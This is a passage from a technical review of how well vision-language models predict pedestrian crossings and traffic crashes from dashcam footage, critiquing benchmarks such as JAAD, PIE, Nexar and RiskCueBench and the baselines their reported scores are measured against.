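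A model can also miss a distant person entirely. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) asked models simple questions about still images of people, vehicles or signs 5 to 50 m away. The questions included whether anyone was crossing the road, how many people there were and which indicator on a truck was flashing. None asked for a distance. The researchers focused on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters because a car's computer has limited memory.

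The two best small models averaged 59.4%, compared with 84.7% for people and 37% for guessing. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from 23 people who each answered 62 questions. InternVL3-78B, which is about 30 times the size of the best small models, reached 66.1%. On real photographs, every model was close to chance at telling which way a person was walking, even at 5 m.

The small models' accuracy at detecting pedestrians fell steadily with distance. When they failed to detect anyone, they tended to answer "no" or "zero", so at long range some scored below chance. These misses are the opposite of the false alarms that larger models raised on harmless scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost always answered that nobody was crossing, yet it was the best of the small models at counting the people crossing. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored 33 percentage points lower when the question about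 people crossing the road began with "Do you see" instead of "Are there" and included "currently".

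## Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

Risk levels calculated from positions and speeds leave out what a pedestrian is about to do, so researchers have tried to predict whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car. They often call this predicting "intention", but most test whether the person went on to cross, and someone may want to cross without doing so.

### Wanting to cross and crossing

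*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) defines intention as a state of mind that comes before an action. A person who wants to reach a shop across the road still intends to cross while waiting for a gap in the traffic or walking to the nearest lights. A camera can record the crossing, but nobody can observe the intention directly, so a dataset needs a substitute for it.

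The two most widely used datasets rely on different substitutes. For *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016) cut 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds from about 240 hours of driving footage. Most of the clips come from Kremenchuk, Ukraine. JAAD has 2,786 pedestrians, of whom 686 have behaviour labels such as walking, standing and looking at the traffic. Its intention label is "no" for bystanders who did not interact with the car and "yes" for everyone else. Rasouli and Kotseruba considered this label too biased to use.

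The 2019 dataset PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) covers 1,842 pedestrians in more than six hours of video from Toronto. People watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and their average answer became the intention label. A separate label records whether the pedestrian crossed in front of the car.

The two labels often differ. By Rasouli and Kotseruba's count, viewers thought that 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians (70%) wanted to cross, but only 499 of 1,781 (28%) crossed in front of the car. The gap is partly because viewers were asked about crossing the street in general, not just in front of the car. Some pedestrians who wanted to cross also presumably waited for the car to pass.

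Intention is also harder to predict than crossing. Rasouli and Kotseruba trained four specialised pedestrian-prediction models on each label. The most accurate got 76% of the intention labels right, while always answering "wants to cross" would have scored 75%. The four models scored 83% to 89% on crossing, compared with 72% for always answering "will not cross".

### The usual test

A model normally receives 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds of video, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds after the last frame. *TrajFusionNet+* (September 2026) describes a specialised model that still uses this set-up.

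JAAD scores also depend on which version of the dataset a study uses. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) explains that one version has mostly people who are crossing or about to cross, while the other adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing. A model that always predicts crossing does well on the first version and badly on the second.

JAAD and PIE classify each pedestrian who has behaviour labels as child, young, adult or senior. The VLM studies below that use either dataset neither count the children nor score them separately. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict whether children will cross, since they may behave less predictably than adults.

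### What the car's speed gives away

According to *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025), the car is stationary in many PIE frames, which makes pedestrians easier to predict. One reason is that the camera is still, and another is that people cross in front of stopped cars. The table, based on Rasouli and Kotseruba's test samples from PIE, shows how strongly crossing is linked to the car being stopped.

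| Car's speed | Samples | Pedestrian crossed | Average precision of PedFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1,002 | 79% | 95% |
| Up to 5 km/h | 359 | 47% | 88% |
| 5–10 km/h | 364 | 28% | 85% |
| 10–20 km/h | 835 | 10% | 73% |
| 20–30 km/h | 1,206 | 7% | 41% |
| Over 30 km/h | 692 | 4% | 16% |

PedFormer, one of the four specialised models, had an average precision of 95% in front of a stationary car and 16% above 30 km/h. Average precision measures how well a model ranks people who cross above people who don't, and random ranking would score about the same as the share who crossed. PedFormer did only slightly better than random in front of a stationary car, where most people crossed, and more than four times better than random above 30 km/h. The fall in its score therefore looks worse than it is. Even so, a score of 16% means most of its alarms at that speed would be false.

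The table also shows how well a program could do without any information about the pedestrian. If it predicted a crossing whenever the car was stationary and no crossing otherwise, it would be right on 85% of these samples, with an F1 of 0.70. The four specialised models had accuracies of 83% to 89% and F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.79.

That shortcut would be dangerous in a warning system. A car has often stopped because its driver has already seen the pedestrian or a red light. A warning matters most when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that is still moving fast, but a model that relies on speed would tend to predict that the pedestrian will not cross. The test samples contain only 25 crossings in front of a car travelling at more than 30 km/h, so a model could miss all of them and lose little accuracy.

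### Asking general-purpose models

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first tests of a VLM on this task in *GPT-4V Takes the Wheel*, using the 2023 version of GPT-4V. They gave the model ten frames at a time from 194 sequences in the JAAD dataset, with a red box around the pedestrian, and asked what the person would do next. Its predictions were right 57% of the time, compared with 70% for the best specialised models.

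GPT-4V's 57% accuracy is worse than it looks, because always answering "crossing" would have scored about 76%. Its precision (the share of predicted crossings that were right) was 83% and its recall (the share of actual crossings it predicted) was 55%. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 76% of the cases were crossings.

The study's examples suggest two reasons for the errors. In one sequence, a pedestrian with a bicycle stood at the roadside as the car approached. The car's movement shifted the person sideways in the image, and GPT-4V described them stepping off the kerb and crossing the road. It revised its answer when the researchers told it to consider the car's motion. GPT-4V was also poor at recognising whether a pedestrian was looking towards the car, with an F1 of 0.39, probably because a head takes up little of the image.

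Later studies improved the scores partly by telling the model how the car was moving. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) gave GPT-4V 16 frames and tried prompts with increasing amounts of detail. Accuracy on their validation samples rose as follows:

- 54% with a plain question about whether the pedestrian intended to cross
- 62% with an instruction to look at posture, limbs and body orientation
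- 64% with the car's speed as a number
- 70% with a description of the car's motion
- 72% with a sentence saying how the speed had changed over the clip

GPT-4V scored 74% on the JAAD test samples and 81% on those from PIE, while the best specialised models in the comparison scored 70% and 91%. Azarmi and colleagues conclude that VLMs outperform most specialised models, but the two groups were probably tested on different tasks. GPT-4V had to predict only the next 16 frames, about half a second. The specialised models' JAAD scores match those in earlier papers, which used the harder test of predicting one to two seconds ahead.

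### Raw video that may have been one frame

In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro short video clips from JAAD instead of separate images. They argue that continuous video preserves hesitation and changes in posture and gaze. Their system, BF-PIP, predicted crossings one second ahead with 73% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best specialised models.

Gemini's published scores again suggest a more modest result. Its precision of 96%, recall of 69% and accuracy of 73% together imply that about 80% of the cases were crossings, so always answering "crossing" would have been about seven points more accurate. The specialised models' scores imply that only 60% to 70% of their cases were crossings, so they were evidently tested on a different mix.

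Gemini distinguished crossers from others to some extent. It predicted a crossing for 69% of the people who crossed and, by the same calculation, for about 11% of those who did not. But much of that ability depended on being given the car's speed, which JAAD describes only in words such as "slowing". Adding the speed raised accuracy from 64% to 73% on clips with a red box around the pedestrian, and from 65% to 70% on clips without the box.

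The box by itself made almost no difference, although it marks the person the question is about. This may be because many clips had only one obvious candidate. Gemini may also have based its answers on the street as a whole more than on the marked pedestrian.

It is also unclear how much video the model received. Each clip lasted about half a second. Zambare and colleagues say the clips ran at 30 frames a second but do not give a sampling rate for Gemini. If they left it at the default of one frame a second, each "continuous" clip may have reached the model as a single frame. The study did not include a run with one still image, which would have shown whether video helped.

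### The pedestrian's own view

A car's camera shows a pedestrian's body but not what the pedestrian can see. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, June 2026) instead used video from the pedestrian's viewpoint. Participants wearing virtual-reality headsets walked through a space shared with automated shuttles. Models received two seconds of this video and predicted whether the participant would cross or give way in the next second. The correct answer depended on how fast the participant then walked, so this study also tested whether models could predict actions.

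Without special training, the best VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 63.2%. Always answering "yield" would have scored 56.7%, and a specialised video model scored 72.7%. Asking Qwen to reason step by step lowered its accuracy. In one example, it recognised a shuttle but described it as moving and already past, when the shuttle had stopped to let the pedestrian cross.

Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 59.3% to 77.7%, and a smaller model designed for questions about first-person video reached 78.9%. Adding the participant's own movement and gaze brought Qwen3-VL-2B to about 83%. Fine-tuning has also helped with footage from cars. *PedestrianQA* reports significant gains on four datasets, including JAAD and PIE.

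Li and colleagues varied the number of frames from 4 to 32. More frames helped the untrained 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL but generally made the 8-billion-parameter version worse. They did not test with only one frame.

| | Model | Accuracy | Best specialised model | Compared with one frame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, JAAD | GPT-4V | 57% | 70% | No |
| Azarmi and colleagues, JAAD | GPT-4V, told the speed | 74% | 70% | No |
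| Azarmi and colleagues, PIE | GPT-4V, told the speed | 81% | 91% | No |
| Zambare and colleagues, JAAD | Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the speed | 73% | 70% | No |
| Li and colleagues, virtual reality | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 63% | 73% | No |
| Li and colleagues, virtual reality | Best fine-tuned model, video only | 79% | 73% | No |

### Why one or two seconds is too late

In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 30 km/h and 3.4 seconds from 70 km/h, given the braking performance that UN and US rules require of new cars. A correct prediction one second before a pedestrian steps out would often come too late for such a driver. Yet of the 40 papers on crossing prediction that Vinkestijn and You reviewed, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and only seven reached four seconds.

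They also cite the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. A self-driving test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before. By their figures, even a surprised driver could have stopped from 70 km/h in 5.6 seconds.

### Signs that appear four seconds early

Predicting further ahead may depend on different evidence. Vinkestijn and You compared how pedestrians in the PIE dataset behaved four seconds before they started to cross or, if they did not cross, four seconds before their track ended.

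| Four seconds before | Crossers | Non-crossers |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% |

Four seconds ahead, head direction is a much better guide to whether a pedestrian will cross than movement towards the road. In the PIE test clips, 27% of pedestrians crossed four seconds later. If the percentages in the table hold for those clips, the chance of crossing is 42% for someone whose head is turned to the road, 14% for someone whose head is not, and 32% for someone moving towards the road. Movement towards the road becomes much more informative in the last two seconds.

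This qualifies the case against still images. In the kerb example, the danger depended on speeds over about two seconds. For a prediction four seconds ahead, much of the available evidence is in posture and setting. One sharp frame can show a turned head, a red light, a zebra crossing or other people already crossing. It could therefore give a useful early estimate of who might cross, even if it isn't enough to predict when.

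At this range, about 66% of crossers were moving in some direction, compared with 36% of non-crossers, which separates the groups nearly as well as head direction does. Vinkestijn and You describe the movement of the two groups as almost identical, but that is true only of movement towards the road. A photograph often shows whether somebody is in mid-stride, but a short video shows it more reliably.

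### How GLANCE-LT works

Vinkestijn and You built GLANCE-LT to use both kinds of evidence. It combines a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with a specialised model that tracks movement.

The VLM receives eight frames spread over 0.53 seconds, tiled into one image with a red box around the pedestrian in each. The prompt explains that the question is about two to four seconds ahead, when a crossing shows in planning more than in movement. It then asks the model to check seven cues:

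- whether the pedestrian is facing or looking at the road
- whether they are waiting at the kerb for a gap or a signal
- whether they are moving towards the road, moving along it or standing still
- whether there is a crosswalk, traffic light or intersection
- whether the light is red or green for the car
- whether anyone else is crossing or about to
- how the car's speed has changed, which the prompt states in a sentence

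The model must answer yes or no, but the software uses the probabilities it gives to the two words. Its score is

*q* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).

The movement model, either TrEP or PVIM, works from the position and size of the box around the pedestrian and the car's speed. PVIM also uses body pose. It produces its own probability of crossing, *p*, and GLANCE-LT combines the two as

*s* = β*p* + (1 − β)*q*,

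where β sets how much weight the movement model gets. If *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the combined score is 0.5. The system predicts a crossing when *s* is above a threshold.

The researchers fine-tuned the VLM on PIE clips that ended two to four seconds before the event. They chose β and the threshold on half of the test clips, scored the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They set every method's threshold this way, but the combined system also had β to adjust, and clips of the same pedestrian may have been in both halves, so its scores may be slightly too high.

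### Results at three and four seconds

The main measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on the threshold or on the share of pedestrians who cross.

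The table gives the AUC of GLANCE-LT and several earlier models. All were trained on PIE except ViCross, whose scores are for the version its developers released. JAAD tests how well the models perform on unfamiliar streets.

| | PIE, 3 s | PIE, 4 s | JAAD, 3 s | JAAD, 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP (movement) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| PVIM (movement) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| VMI (images and movement) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
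| ViCross (VLM) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| GLANCE-LT, VLM only | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On PIE, the VLM alone was worse than either movement model, even though the analysis of cues suggests that posture and setting matter more at this range. Combining it with TrEP raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.73 at three seconds and from 0.62 to 0.66 at four seconds, although the AUC at four seconds rose by only 0.01.

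On JAAD, the movement models did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. The VLM alone scored 0.63 at four seconds, compared with 0.56 for the best earlier model. Vinkestijn and You take this as evidence that what the VLM learned transfers better to new places.

The JAAD sample is too small to establish that. Only 59 clips were long enough for the four-second test, and about 20 of them ended in a crossing. With so few cases, the standard error of an AUC of 0.63 is about 0.08, so the lead of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. It is even uncertain whether the VLM did better than random guessing, which would score 0.5. The VLM also scored higher at four seconds than at three, which is more likely to be noise than a real advantage of predicting further ahead.

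ViCross, the closest earlier system, is a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B that divides images into patches of varying resolution so that distant pedestrians remain recognisable. GLANCE-LT's VLM beat it at every interval on both datasets, but ViCross had been trained to predict only one to two seconds ahead. When Vinkestijn and You retrained it for two to four seconds, its AUC on PIE at four seconds fell from 0.71 to 0.58. Training for the longer interval should have helped, so the retraining probably went wrong, and the lower score is not a fair measure of ViCross's ability.

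### Which cues the model used

The researchers also removed cues from the prompt, or left only one, and fine-tuned the VLM again each time. These are some of the results on PIE, without the movement model.

| Cues in the prompt | AUC, 3 s | AUC, 4 s | F1, 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| All seven | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| All except head and gaze | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| All except the car's speed | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
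| Only head and gaze | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Only the traffic light | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Only the car's speed | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Removing the car's speed lowered performance more than removing any other cue, while removing the head-and-gaze cue did not lower it at all. Speed alone gave a slightly higher F1 than all seven cues together, at four seconds and at every shorter interval. The scores therefore give little support to the idea that GLANCE-LT succeeds by inferring what a pedestrian plans to do. Much of its success may come from the link between slow cars and crossing pedestrians.

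The comparison could understate how much the model relies on visual cues, because removing the speed sentence takes away information, while removing the line about head and gaze takes away only an instruction. The head is still in the picture, and the model could have learned to use it during fine-tuning. Vinkestijn and You also point out that the cues overlap, so others can make up for a missing one. Blurring the pedestrian's head would better test whether the model uses it.

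Differences of a few hundredths may also be noise, because the researchers trained each version only once. With all six visual cues, the model had an AUC of 0.70 at four seconds, compared with 0.77 with the traffic light alone. It is hard to see why five more cues would make the model worse, so AUC may vary by about 0.07 between training runs.

The heads may also have been too small for the VLM to make out. To fit the model on one processor, the researchers shrank every frame to 336 by 336 pixels. A pedestrian 150 pixels tall in PIE's full high-definition video would shrink to about 47 pixels, with a head about six pixels high. GPT-4V also had trouble with gaze in the 2023 test. Vinkestijn and You suggest giving the model a close-up of the pedestrian alongside the full frame. This might let it use the cue that separated the two groups so well in their analysis.

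They do not report a single-frame baseline, which they could easily run by repeating one frame eight times in the tiled image. If the score did not drop, the posture and setting visible in one frame would be enough to explain the VLM's contribution.

*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a system built on roughly that assumption. A VLM describes a single image from the car's camera, and a language model combines the description with a log of how the car and the pedestrian have moved. The language model then judges whether the pedestrian will give way, and whether they are a child, an adult or a senior, so that the car can leave a different safety margin for each age group. The system was right in 92.3% of simulated encounters, compared with 73.5% to 82.4% for models based on movement alone. On real footage from PIE, it was right in 21 of 24 scenes.

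## Predicting a crash from the seconds before it

Most pedestrians cross roads safely, so a system that predicts a crossing still has to predict whether anyone will get hurt. Crash prediction tests measure this more directly. A model receives driving footage that stops before a crash, or at an ordinary moment in a safe drive, and predicts whether a crash will follow.

The footage has to end before the accident because a model shown the accident only needs to recognise it. In an early trial for *From Sports to Safety* (2026), a test of whether VLMs can infer physical hazards, a model detected the hazard in 41 of 60 cases when shown the whole video, but in only 29 when the video ended before the accident.

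### Three collections of dashcam footage

Most of these tests use one of three datasets. The Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD) has five-second clips from cities in Taiwan, 620 with a crash and 1,130 without, according to *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (2021). *DADA-2000* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2019) has 2,000 clips covering 54 kinds of accident and includes data on where people looked while watching them. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) released 1,500 longer clips from the dashcam company Nexar, which also set a separate test for a public competition.

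| | DAD | DADA-2000 | Nexar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 5 s | 11 s | 40 s |
| Dangerous clips in the usual test set | 165 of 466 | varies by study | 672 of 1,344 |
| Does the footage include the crash? | Yes, in the last half-second | Yes | Not in the test clips |

The datasets also differ in what counts as a crash. Nexar counts near-collisions as dangerous, so "yes" can be the right answer even if the cars never touch. In DADA-2000, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the filming car is sometimes in the accident and sometimes only records it. *BADAS* (2025) argues that a driver needs warnings about accidents involving their own car, and describes relabelling the older datasets to separate these from the rest. The relabelled DAD test set has 13 crashes, down from 165, because it leaves out crashes that didn't involve the filming car and those with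 too little footage beforehand.

Nexar's dangerous test clips end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, according to *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026). In the kerb example, a human driver needs a warning about 2 seconds ahead, so even a warning at 1.5 seconds is too late. Automatic braking could still prevent the crash at 1.5 seconds, but at 0.5 seconds it can only reduce the speed of the impact.

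### Average precision and mean warning time

Researchers usually report average precision. A model gives each clip a risk score, and the researchers rank the clips from highest score to lowest. At each dangerous clip, they calculate the share of clips up to and including that one that are dangerous, then average those shares. If the only dangerous clips in a list of five are in first and third place, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83.

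Ranking clips at random gives an average precision of about 0.50 on the Nexar test set, 0.35 on the original DAD test set and 0.04 on the relabelled DAD test set, in line with the share of dangerous clips in each. The same average precision can therefore be excellent on one dataset and no better than chance on another.

Mean warning time, or mean time-to-accident, is the average time between a model's first warning and the crash, counting only the crashes it predicted. A model that warned from the first frame of every DAD clip would score about 4.5 seconds, close to the maximum. For this reason, *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (2020) treats a long warning time as meaningless unless average precision is also high.

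Leaving missed crashes out of the average warning time can also make a weaker model look better. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of BADAS-2.0, Nexar's crash predictor. The smallest had the longest average warning time, 1.46 seconds against 1.31 for the largest, but it predicted 85.5% of events while the largest predicted 91.3%. The smallest model missed crashes that developed late, and including them would have lowered its average.

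### Thirty drivers and five models

*Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between people and VLMs. It uses 50 accident videos and 50 safe ones from DADA-2000, with five two-second clips cut from each. Consecutive clips overlap by a second, and the last one ends half a second before the collision, or before the end of a safe video. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order and pressed a key to say whether an accident would happen in the next few seconds. Five VLMs did the same task with six differently worded prompts.

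The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for spotting accidents and for spotting safe drives. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50, and always giving the same answer would score 0.33.

| Clip ends before the event by | 4.5 s | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
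| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

People gained 0.42 between the first clip and the last, while Gemini gained 0.08 and o4-mini 0.07. The two commercial models barely improved until the final clip, where their total gains were about the size of the margin of error (0.07 to 0.08).

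This nearly flat line is the most direct sign of snapshot judgment in tests of crash prediction. The five clips from a video usually show much the same road, weather and traffic, but the positions and movements of the road users change. A model that judged danger by the type of scene would give similar answers to all five clips, so its score would hardly rise as the crash approached. Shuffling frames tests for the same weakness but produces unrealistic videos, whereas these clips are ordinary footage.

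The models' higher scores on the earliest clip are not evidence of foresight. People scored below chance on that clip, probably because they mostly answered "no accident", which is reasonable when nothing has started to go wrong. On later clips, people improved mainly on the accident videos. Agreement between people also rose, from 0.13 to 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

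The models' answers to the six prompts agreed much less, with a kappa below 0.3 for every clip. This makes it less clear that the models were making snapshot judgments of each street, which should have produced roughly the same answer however the question was worded. The flat line shows that they made little use of the growing evidence, but not what they relied on instead. Qwen2.5-VL's scores are close to the 0.33 that a fixed answer would get, so it probably gave the same answer for most clips.

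The test also does not isolate motion. Half a second before a collision, a single frame may show a car filling the lane ahead, so a model that scores 0.62 on the last clip may be missing static evidence as well as motion. The study has no single-frame baseline to separate the two failures.

People also didn't clearly outperform the commercial models until the clips ended 1.5 seconds before the event, which is usually too late to warn a surprised driver. At 2.5 seconds, the last of the five end points that would leave the driver in the kerb example time to stop, people scored 0.59 and the models 0.56 and 0.57.

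### Telling the models where to look

Ryu and Wallraven tried two ways of directing the models' attention: adding an instruction to the prompt, such as to pay special attention to the vehicle, and enhancing the parts of each frame that the drivers had looked at.

| Clip ends before the event by | 4.5 s | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
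| Gemini 2.5 Flash, gaze | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| o4-mini, prompt | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini, gaze | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The extra instruction helped both models, but it raised o4-mini's score most on clips far from the crash, so the score changed even less as the crash approached. Those early clips show little sign of a crash, so the 0.07 gain there probably came from the model answering "accident" more readily rather than following events better.

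Gaze guidance, which enhanced the part of the image that drivers had been watching as the danger developed, slightly lowered both commercial models' scores on the final clip. It should have helped if the models' main problem was focusing on the wrong part of the image, although enhancing part of an image may be a weak way to direct a model's attention.

The researchers also estimated which types of object most influenced InternVL3's answers, and compared that ranking with one based on where people looked. The model's ranking matched the human ranking less closely than people's rankings matched each other. But on accident videos, a closer match was not associated with more accurate predictions, so the difference in rankings does not by itself explain the errors.

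An earlier virtual-reality study, *Seeing What Matters* (Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, 2025), had a different result near the end. Seventy-one people drove towards a fork in the road, knowing that one branch led off a cliff. As they got close, trees suddenly blocked the safe branch, and they had to choose in an instant. Thirty other people and several VLMs and vision-only models watched short clips of the approach and predicted which way each driver would go.

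People predicted better than the AI systems overall, but not in the last period before the event. Both kinds of model became more accurate as the fork approached, even though they relied on much the same parts of the scene throughout. This may be because the car is already pointing towards one branch by then, so a single frame is enough. A street accident does not have two fixed outcomes, and the car's heading is weaker evidence of what another road user will do.

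### RiskCueBench

Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) reported a larger gap between people and models in *RiskCueBench*. They showed models only the part of each dangerous video between the first visible sign of trouble and the start of the accident. The benchmark has 502 driving clips (252 dangerous) and 484 protest clips (217 dangerous).

On the driving clips, the best model, a Flash version of Gemini 3, had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.98 for humans. The ten open models scored between 0.53 and 0.66. On protests, where the warning signs include raised batons and people preparing to throw things, Gemini scored 0.67 and humans scored 0.97.

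Gemini barely outperforms a program that predicts a crash every time. Such a program would have an F1 of 0.67 on the driving clips, 0.02 below Gemini and higher than every open model. Luo and colleagues list 0.50 as the score for random guessing, a lower baseline that makes the models look better.

Luo and colleagues also reordered the frames. F1 stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 on crashes and between 0.57 and 0.59 on protests, whether the frames were in order, shuffled, reversed, or had their two halves swapped. They conclude that current VLMs lack genuine temporal reasoning.

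Reversing or shuffling the frames could hardly have changed the crash score, because the models typically saw only one or two frames of each dangerous clip. Those clips last 1.4 seconds on average, and the models received one frame per second. Reversing a single frame changes nothing, and shuffling two leaves them in the original order half the time. The protest result is more informative because those clips are longer, averaging 6 seconds when dangerous and 18 when safe. Even so, the protest score may have stayed the same because a raised baton looks threatening in any order.

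Clip length may also reveal which clips are dangerous. Safe driving clips last 3.5 seconds on average, more than twice as long as the dangerous ones, so they usually supply three or four frames. If the lengths in each group follow a bell curve with the spread that Luo and colleagues report, a program that labelled every clip under 2.5 seconds as dangerous would be right about 94% of the time. The models evidently did not use this cue, since none came close to that score. The people may have noticed it, however, and a model trained on these clips would almost certainly learn to use it.

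The choice of videos is another reason for caution. To find hard cases, Luo and colleagues ran five VLMs and kept the videos on which they disagreed. When five models split three to two on a yes-or-no question, either 40% or 60% of them are right, so their average accuracy on such videos must be close to chance. The results then include versions of several of these models. The selection may have affected the protest videos more than the crash videos, because the researchers skipped several filtering steps for the driving footage, which had already been cleaned.

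Some of the numbers also conflict. In the text, Qwen3-VL-8B is the best model on crashes, with an F1 of 0.72, but its F1 in the results table is 0.64. MiMo-RL's F1 is 0.43 in the text and 0.63 in the table. The text also reports an average length of 2.4 seconds for dangerous driving clips, but that is the average for dangerous and safe clips together. The best model scores far below people in both the text and the table, but the conflicts make any ranking of the models unreliable.

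Luo and colleagues analysed 120 of Gemini's wrong answers on the driving clips and found faulty reasoning in 92.5% of them and misperception in 38.3%, with many answers showing both. In one clip, the car ahead braked suddenly while the filming car was still approaching. Gemini mentioned the braking but identified no risk because nothing had collided yet, which is a failure to anticipate. Other answers are harder to interpret. When a clip showed a car driving towards the camera on the wrong side of the road, Gemini described an empty underground car park. An answer so unrelated to the video could mean that the clip never reached the model properly.

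### General-purpose models against trained predictors

Specialised crash predictors learn from thousands of labelled clips, while a VLM used "zero-shot" gets only a question or a set of captions, with no training on the task. *Reading Risk*, by Avena, Couto and Costa, tested how well zero-shot prediction works on the DAD dataset using MobileCLIP, a small caption-matching model similar to CLIP.

The captions describe safe driving, mildly risky situations and accidents, each phrased as a view from a dashcam. For every frame, the software converts the captions' match scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The risk score is the total probability of the accident captions.

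Scoring each frame separately gave an average precision of 48.6%. The best of three ways of combining neighbouring frames raised it to 50.9%. The mean warning time was between 2.3 and 2.5 seconds. Four trained predictors in the comparison scored between 48.1% and 62.2%, and some recent ones exceed 70% but give much less warning.

A random ranking would score about 35%, so MobileCLIP's score of nearly 50% is only 15.5 points above chance. Most of that gain came from single frames, and combining frames added just 2.3 points. The combining methods average what the frames look like, with more weight on recent ones in some versions, and never calculate how anything moved. MobileCLIP therefore matched an early trained predictor almost entirely from how individual frames looked. The result depends as much on DAD as on the model, because crowded, chaotic streets are probably more common in DAD's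 crash clips than in its other clips.

Larger VLMs have not reliably done better. The table shows results from Goldshmidt and colleagues' comparison, some of which Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini published in *BADAS-3.0* in November 2026. It gives average precision (AP) and, where available, AUC, for which random scores average 0.5. DoTA is another collection of accident footage, and DAD is the relabelled version.

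| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AP | AUC | Qwen3-VL-2B, AP | AUC | BADAS-2.0, AP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 0.54 | – | 0.71 | – | 0.94 | – |
| DAD | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DoTA | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DADA-2000 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Gemini did better on DAD than on DoTA when measured by AUC, although its average precision was much higher on DoTA. Nearly any ranking gets a high average precision on DoTA because most of its clips are crashes. Crashes are rare in the DAD test set, so a few safe clips near the top of the list sharply lower average precision. Gemini's AUC of 0.90 on DAD is only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.06, because the test included only 13 crashes. Its DAD figures cannot be compared with MobileCLIP's 50.9%, because MobileCLIP was tested on the same 301 safe clips but with 165 crashes.

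On Nexar, where half the clips are dangerous, Gemini barely beat a random ranking, while Qwen3-VL-2B, a far smaller model, scored 0.71. Gemini's answer format may partly explain its poor result. Goldshmidt and colleagues could not access its token probabilities, so they had a fine-tuned version write its risk estimate as a decimal. If the original model answered the same way and favoured a few round numbers, as GPT-4V did when it rated photographs, many clips would tie and the ranking would be less accurate.

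BADAS-2.0 had the advantage of training on 178,500 labelled videos, many from the same company's dashcams as the test. But it also beat the VLMs on the other three collections, so training on footage from those dashcams cannot explain its whole lead.

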